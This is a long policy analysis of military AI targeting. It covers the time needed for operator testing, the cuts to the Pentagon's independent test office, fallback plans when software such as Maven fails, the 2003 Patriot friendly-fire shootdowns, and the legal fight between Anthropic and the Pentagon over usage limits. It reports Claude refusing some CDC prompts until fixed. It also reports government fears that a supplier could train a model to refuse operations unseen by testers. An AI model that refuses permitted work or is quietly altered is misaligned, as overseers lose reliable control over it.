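The January 2026 strategy allows 30 days between a model's public release and its use. That is enough time for automated tests, since a computer can run a recogniser on thousands of labelled images overnight, but tests with people take much longer.

Suppose five teams each follow four targets a day from detection to approval, completing 20 trials a day in total. If installing the model and preparing the exercise take two weeks, the teams have about ten working days left, enough for 200 trials. Even with no failures, 200 trials would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent, and there would be no time to fix a fault and retest. Completing 3,000 trials would take the same teams 150 working days, or about seven months.

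Recent approvals have taken longer than the 30-day deadline. In August 2026 the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Approving a supplier's first product probably takes longer than approving its next model, so 30 days may still be feasible for later models. But targeting software also needs other tests besides security testing.

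The Pentagon could ease the conflict by getting models from suppliers before public release. It could also let staff use a new model for office work after 30 days but keep the previous one for targeting until tests with operators are complete.

### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress established the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in combat, independently of the officials who buy them. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic tests of the M2 Bradley armoured vehicle. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The director cannot veto a weapon, but a major programme normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on it.

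Of the 11 systems whose combat effectiveness the office could judge in fiscal year 2025, it rated four effective, four partly effective and three not effective (DOT&E, *FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The 36 percent rated effective was below the 53 percent of the previous nine years, but with so few systems the difference could easily be due to chance. The reasons some tests were inadequate are more relevant to AI than these ratings. Some systems went into early use before any operational testing, and some tests used a different version from the one troops received. Both problems are likely with software that changes every few weeks.

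On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. He said it had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He also ended the office's contractor support within a week, which affected 100 to 200 people, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports.

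Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the unit totals in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 but may omit some posts. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, about a third of the first figure or about half of the second.

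The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided they no longer needed its oversight. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying new technology. Staff told GAO they feared the armed services could use that route to avoid certain legally required tests.

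GAO concluded that the cuts limited the "depth and breadth" of oversight, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught without the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find, because a smaller office also uncovers fewer faults.

Even before the cuts, the office warned in its January 2025 annual report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI, according to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its latest report, DOT&E calls for more expertise in software and data to measure the risks of AI systems. It also wants the red teams that attack Pentagon networks to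 have more people and to know more about AI-based attacks. It plans to study which skills the testing workforce has lost.

As of 30 September 2025, the office's public list included TITAN, an Army ground station that processes intelligence for targeting, but not Maven. Maven has since become a formal programme, so a later list may include it, but the public may not be able to check.

Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes an August 2026 complaint by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon access card to see them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. This concern is reasonable for new reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw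 those that anyone could have copied for years. The office could publish its overall ratings and keep the details of each weakness secret, as it already does with its classified reports.

### Who should do the testing?

Suppliers and the units that use the software have advantages as testers. A supplier's engineers can inspect the model and fix a fault the same day. Intelligence staff see the software's output every day and know which mistakes matter. An outside office may need months to learn as much.

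GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test repeatedly during development and keep collecting opinions from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the Navy rejected the other, which concerned formal agreements for collecting users' feedback. The article also reports that major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first working version, and that GAO blames delays partly on problems with testing. Faults are much cheaper to fix if engineers find them early in development than if independent testers find them years later.

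DOT&E wants to go further and "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between suppliers' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. This would avoid repeating work but make the independent office more dependent on data from companies that want to sell the product.

A supplier's test data can mislead even if nobody falsifies it. If software is wrong 2 percent of the time, it has about a 13 percent chance of a perfect score on a 100-case test. If the supplier runs ten such tests with different cases, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 76 percent. Its sales team might then report only a perfect score, sincerely regarding the other tests as practice. To prevent this, the Pentagon could require suppliers to register each test beforehand and hand over all the results.

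Supporters of rapid fielding make a good argument that continuous testing in use finds faults sooner than long tests beforehand. A fault that affects one target in 1,000 has about a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 trials. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, it would appear roughly every three days. But each appearance could be a strike on the wrong building, and the force would learn from it only if somebody checked what the building was. The argument is much more convincing for software that orders spare parts, because its users soon notice when the wrong part arrives.

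Running a new model in "shadow mode" offers many of the same benefits with much less danger. The model processes the same live data as the old one, but nobody uses its output to plan strikes. At 340 targets a day, testers would have 3,000 real cases in nine days. Analysts would still have to use separate evidence to establish what each target was. Testers would not learn how staff react to the new model, so the force would also need exercises.

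ARI proposes that AI systems be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document their tests, training data and known faults. This would work well as a first check, because the Pentagon can still choose another product at that point. But the certificate would describe the version the supplier had at the time, and a model inside a targeting platform may change several times a year.

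Testing is probably best divided between suppliers and units, which would test continuously and report everything they found, and an independent office. The office would keep a set of test cases secret from them, set the pass marks before seeing any results, repeat a sample of the tests and have the power to suspend a version used for targeting. DOT&E is the obvious candidate, but it would need new legal powers and many more people who understand AI. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it neither names an office to do this nor directs any money to it.

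## What happens when the AI fails or is withdrawn?

If testers suspended a version of Maven's software mid-campaign, the headquarters using it would still have targets to check that afternoon. A crash, a jammed radio link or a supplier's departure would leave it in a similar position. The right fallback mode depends on why the software is unavailable.

### Four ways to lose the software

The table sketches how a force could plan for each situation. It is a proposal, not a description of American practice.

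| Situation | Trigger | Who orders the fallback | What the force does | How it returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly down | No new data for ten minutes | The officer on watch | Works by hand from the last saved records, starting with the most urgent targets | Staff load the data they missed and approve waiting strikes again |
| Silently wrong | Spot checks find too many errors | Any reviewer can pause a class of targets, and an officer outside the cell decides when to resume | Halts strikes that rely on the faulty output and rechecks approved targets | Engineers fix the fault and testers try new cases |
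| Cut off by jamming | The link stays down longer than a set limit | The commander, before launch | A weapon aborts or attacks only a target that a person has already approved | Staff compare records from both ends of the link before new strikes |
| No longer supplied | A contract ends, a government bans the product or a company closes | The defense secretary or the programme's head | Switches to a second model that has already passed tests for the job, or does without | A permanent replacement passes the full tests |

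Silent errors are the hardest failures to plan for because nothing alerts the operators. Suppose reviewers check 50 proposals a day against fresh evidence and normally find 2 percent of them wrong. If they pause the software whenever they find five or more errors in a day, chance alone will cause a pause about once in ten months. If the true error rate jumps to 10 percent, they have a 57 percent chance of pausing the software on the first day and a 92 percent chance of doing so within three days. In three days, software making 1,000 proposals a day would have produced about 300 wrong ones, so the pause has to cover targets that commanders have approved but not yet struck.

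Users sometimes notice a decline in an AI system's performance without a formal check. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers in the Army's Maven exercises who saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. In a war, the targets are real and the developers may be harder to reach.

Restarting a platform also has dangers. If it crashes with 30 approved strikes waiting and sends them all when it recovers five hours later, a missile truck that was one of the targets may have left, and a bus may be parked in its place. Approvals should therefore lapse during an outage.

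### What the rules say about stopping

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the limits its commander and operator intended to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. If that weapon is a drone and jamming has cut its link to the operator, it must end the attack. The directive lets designers decide how, so the drone might fly home or dive into the sea.

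This requirement helps only if the weapon can detect that it has gone outside its limits. A drone that mistakes a water tanker for a launcher while within its permitted area and time limits would detect no breach and would not stop. For such cases the directive relies on human operators, who must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off and controls that show the system's status. A weapon that counts as operator-supervised must also let them end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

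The directive defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, decoys, coding errors, human mistakes and even a "perceived" loss of function. But it also specifies that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so it does not treat a permanent halt as the safe answer.

None of these clauses covers Maven, which is not a weapon. The Pentagon's "governable" principle does cover it and requires an off switch, but having an off switch doesn't prepare a headquarters to work without the system. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from degraded performance, but the public text never uses the term after defining it. The classified annex may contain more about it.

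### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the second under a fallback that commanders had introduced because of the first loss. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who led the Army's internal work on improving operators' vigilance after the accidents, gives the fullest account of the operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

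In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, and the Army's original guidance was not to use it. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control every step.

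On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles when a British Tornado began its descent towards a nearby air base. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

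American investigators found that the battery's crew had followed procedures and blamed a fault in the Tornado's identification transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed about the fault but treated it as one of eight contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful for planning because some of those factors were visible before the shot. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. It also lacked one set of identification codes. McCarthy, in an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the crew had no second way of identifying the aircraft. The battery was already degraded, yet its rules still let it fire in self-defence as if it had complete information.

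The accounts differ on how much the crew decided. The British summary describes the crew choosing to launch, while the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Both could be true if the crew had been trained to trust the computer's classification.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before each shot. Crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

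The fallback failed because returning a launcher to "ready" both prepared it to fire and permitted it to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have separated the two, but Hawley considers it inadequate against ballistic missiles. Designers could have added a hold-fire setting that stayed on until someone deliberately turned it off.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get that permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

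Commanders could easily have missed the problem beforehand. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in every 20,500. But it made only 11 engagements, the other nine against enemy missiles, so about 18 percent were mistakes. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success and thought a largely automatic system would suit heavy missile attacks, but it recommended more operator control when many friendly aircraft are flying.

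The Army later changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions, though Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests. Misidentification also happens with systems other than Patriot. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*. Both crew members ejected safely.

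### A rule for the other 900 targets

Suppose a targeting cell handles 1,000 proposals a day with software but only 100 by hand. (The numbers are invented, but the ratio matches the tenfold increase that CSIS attributes to Maven.) If the software fails, 20 people on 12-hour shifts can spend 2.4 hours of labour on each of 100 proposals. If commanders still insist that the cell handle all 1,000, each proposal gets about 14 minutes, the same as before the outage but without the software's help. The cell therefore needs a rule, set before any outage, for the 900 proposals it can't handle by hand.

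| Kind of proposal | Per day | Checked by hand | What happens to the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Enemy forces about to attack friendly troops | 40 | 40 | None left over |
| Other mobile targets | 160 | 40 | 120 lapse when their position reports expire |
| Fixed military sites | 800 | 20 | 780 wait |

The rule doesn't cover targets that nobody finds. If the image recogniser is down, some of the day's 1,000 proposals will never be made, and one of the missed targets may be a launcher preparing to fire. Some staff therefore have to keep searching images by hand instead of working through the saved list.

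After a three-day outage, 2,340 fixed sites would be waiting. If the restored software can handle 1,000 proposals a day and 1,000 new ones arrive each day, the cell will never clear the backlog. If it can handle 1,200 a day, clearing the backlog would take about 12 days. A commander might sensibly drop the least important sites, and staff should recheck the records of the others, since a building's use can change even during a short outage.

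The gap could become much wider. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. One hour at that pace would equal ten days of this cell's manual work.

### Could people still do the work by hand?

Probasco also compares roughly 20 people using Maven with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which suggests that each person did about 100 times as much with the software. If so, the 20-person cell in the example could manage only 10 targets a day by hand. Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, said the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations*. That smaller gain would put the cell's manual capacity at 100 targets a day. The two claims concern different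 tasks, and neither is based on a test of what the same people could do without the software.

That measurement would probably be lower today than when the software was new, because people lose skills they don't use. The Army's briefing on the 2003 accidents found that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

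Research in other professions suggests which skills people lose first. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but had more trouble working out where they were without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Analysts might similarly remain good at reading a photograph but forget how to combine it with other reports. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, Polish doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it, and in 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

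Practice would help, but Hawley warns that routine simulator sessions often fail to prepare people for the unusual situations in which they have to take over. A useful drill would start without warning, with half the day's work unfinished and a few false records in the database. The Army is building Maven into its command-and-control courses (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). Officers need that training, but those who have learned targeting only with Maven would have no manual skills to fall back on.

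### When a supplier leaves

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' analysis describes this as a ban on "kill switches", backed by the threat of losing the contract. The threat may deter a company, but cancelling its contract would not restore a model it had already switched off.

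A stronger, technical safeguard would be for the military to run its own copy of a model on its own computers, so that the supplier could not withdraw it remotely. According to Clubic, Palantir's Shyam Sankar argues that institutions should, when they need to, keep control of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Some models now in Maven, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, have published weights. But a military that runs its own copy may have to find and repair faults itself.

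The ban could also slow an urgent repair. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises it as covering any disabling, degrading or modification without prior approval. If a supplier discovered at midnight that an update made its recognition software label school buses as launchers, it would need approval before disabling or fixing the software. To avoid leaving the fault in place, the Pentagon would need someone on duty at all hours who could approve a shutdown.

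In the best-documented withdrawal so far, however, the customer dropped the supplier. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran campaign began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the company over permitted uses. An official had already conceded that Anthropic's model, Claude, would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Some military users delayed replacing Claude, and others prepared to switch back if the dispute ended, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

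Pentagon users estimated that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months, mostly to rebuild connections with other software and revalidate the systems (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*). The Pentagon announced in October that it had finished, eight months after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said Claude was still supporting operations against Iran in the week before the October announcement (TVN24, *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). Both accounts could be right if that support ran outside Maven.

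Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Sankar said the change had not disrupted operations. Both men have an interest in a smooth transition, and neither gave error rates. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. It is also not publicly known how much of the lengthy validation users expected was done.

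NSPM-11's clause would not have prevented this withdrawal, because the government ordered it. The memorandum does let agencies use waivers of up to a year to delay ending a contract with a company that repeatedly acts against its policies. Such a waiver would have covered the eight months but not the 18 months.

Michael also called it a mistake to rely on a single model, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. This helps most if the models fail independently. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are unrelated, both models will be down together for less than an hour a year. If both run in a data centre that is itself down for 20 hours a year, both will be down for at least those 20 hours. Having eight approved model suppliers would also help little if Maven itself, the platform built largely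 by Palantir, failed.

A second model is a usable reserve only if staff have tested it on the same tasks and know its faults. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators bypass systems they do not trust. Running one day's work a month through the reserve model would show whether it still works with the current data and screens.

### Is a manual reserve worth its cost?

Keeping 2,000 people ready in case the software fails would cancel one of the software's main benefits. A smaller reserve could take much less staff time. If manual work takes 100 times as many people, a reserve of 200 could do a tenth of what a 20-person cell does with Maven. If the reservists had other jobs and practised for two of their 20 working days each month, the time lost would equal 20 full-time posts, the same number as in the cell. A tenth of the cell's output might be enough to cover the most urgent threats to friendly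 troops, but it could not sustain a campaign like the one against Iran.

The more serious objection is that stopping can get soldiers killed. If the object approaching the Patriot battery in Kuwait had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have died waiting for the computer to reclassify it. Ordering missile defence crews to stop everything whenever the software is in doubt would be reckless, and enemies would learn to create that doubt deliberately.

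But a force can often make a system safer without shutting it down. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Both measures would have left the batteries able to shoot. Stopping does much less harm in the case of the warehouse in the port town, because staff can usually check the building by hand the next day. If missiles are being fired from its yard, it belongs among the 40 proposals that staff check first.

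## Who may limit what military AI is used for?

The Pentagon stopped using Claude because Anthropic would not drop two limits on what customers could do with it. A supplier's terms are only one way to limit what military AI is used for, and they are harder to enforce than this dispute might suggest.

### Five sources of limits

Limits on military AI can come from the law, rules of engagement, the software itself, a supplier's contract, or Congress. Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom troops may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. The table gives an invented example of a limit from each source for the port town.

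| Source | Example | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No attack on the warehouse unless it is a military objective | Courts and military prosecutors, usually after the strike | Congress, or states that agree a treaty |
| Rules of engagement | No strike within 500 metres of homes without a general's approval | Commanders, before and during an operation | The officer who issued them, or a superior |
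| Software | The drone cannot attack outside a set area | The program, at the moment of attack | Whoever controls its settings or code |
| Supplier's contract | The model may not guide an autonomous weapon | The supplier, by suing or refusing further business | Both parties, by agreement |
| Legislation and funding | No money for weapons that operators cannot stop | Congress and its auditors, through budgets and reports | Congress |

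Language models can also be trained to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The version for national security agencies also has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute, lists these details as undisputed facts.

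According to the same order, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was only a contractual limit. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. If an officer had used Claude to guide an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it. A supplier therefore has the most influence before it delivers a model.

Congress can ban a product more easily than a use. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defence authorisation act for 2019 effectively stopped the government from using certain equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek. An auditor can look for a banned product in purchasing records, but a banned use is harder to find because the same model can both summarise supply reports and rank targets.

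### How a limit is written, checked and overridden

Suppose a commander wants to use an autonomous drone to attack a missile truck near a port. The order allows the drone to attack only missile launchers, only between 09:00 and 11:00, and only within a four-by-three-kilometre area that excludes the town centre. Staff copy these limits into a mission file, and the drone's software checks them before the drone attacks.

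| Limit | What the drone measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 300 metres inside the edge | Pass |
| Before 11:00 | 10:52, with impact expected at 10:54 | Pass |
| Missile launcher, with a score of at least 0.90 | "Missile launcher", 0.93 | Pass |

The drone then destroys a water tanker. Its software can measure time and position directly, so those limits are fairly reliable unless the enemy interferes with satellite navigation. The limit on target type is only as reliable as the image recogniser.

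Limits on area and time still reduce the harm that a poor recogniser can do. If it mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a launcher, and 500 lorries cross the region in a day, it will misidentify about ten. If only 20 cross the permitted area during the permitted two hours, the expected number of misidentified lorries is 0.4.

Suppose the real launcher is late and the commander wants to keep hunting until 14:00. If the rules of engagement reserve that decision for a higher headquarters, an officer there has to approve a new mission file. The drone should reject any file without that officer's digital signature, and the log should keep both versions of the file. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can extend the time, so the drone should stop at 11:00.

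The deputy defense secretary can also waive the Directive 3000.09 reviews for such a drone, but since the 2026 act the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. The notice does not give Congress a veto. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 10,000 targets before the notice was due.

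### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

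The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

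One of two incidents that made the Pentagon more suspicious was a December meeting. Under Secretary Emil Michael says Anthropic's leaders told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call would be a serious problem in combat. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

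Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or the operation's legality. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

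On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would imply that the military needed a product from a company he was also threatening to label a risk.

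Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

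### Two laws and two opposite rulings

In early March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, but the challenges went to different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
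| First decision | Blocked the measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, on 25 September |

The Pentagon's main worry was that Anthropic would alter Claude if the company disliked an operation. A government lawyer told the California court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so it would not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

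Judge Rita Lin found nothing to support this fear. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Lin also pointed to the government's own conduct. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

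Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. But she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers.

The Washington court was more cautious from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so "manipulates" how it works. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends on what a supplier does, not its motive, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon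 Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The courts' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic cannot reach into a Pentagon computer and change Claude, but it could train the next version to refuse more, and testers might not notice. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They have a point, because a model could pass 1,000 test prompts and refuse one that nobody tried. But this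 is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that officials no longer trusted it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may overstate the danger, but the reading is broad because the majority took "manipulate" to include "control". A company that fits a speed limiter to an army truck, for example, also controls how its product works.

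Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the September ruling is overturned, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

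### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. He runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns. The January strategy requires the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so the companies that have since signed contracts for Maven's language models have presumably accepted some version of it.

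Under a contract term that allows any lawful use, the supplier can no longer object that a lawful use breaks the contract. The term does not oblige the supplier to make its model good at every lawful task, and it still allows technical safeguards that both sides want.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, added a penalty for suppliers that do not cooperate. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The penalty also covers subcontracts, which matters because the Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms. An agency can end a contract "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, or "for default", which treats the supplier as having failed to perform and can leave it liable for costs. Agency heads must personally report any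 waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this clause as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)), but the text is less clear. It bans any company from having the capability to "prevent use of" a military AI system, which plainly covers a remote off switch but perhaps not a written limit that the supplier can enforce only in court. A single refusal also would not amount to a pattern. Many suppliers will probably drop their limits anyway, because they could lose their contracts by testing what the clause means.

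### The case for leaving it to the government

In a post ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Trump declared that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". There is a serious democratic argument for this position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If a company can block a lawful operation because it dislikes the policy, it has unelected power over national defense.

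There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Suppose eight suppliers each prohibit two of 20 military tasks, and their choices are unrelated. On average, all eight models could be used for only about nine of the tasks (20 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 8.6). Staff would have to remember which model could do what, and a backup model might be barred from the task it was needed for.

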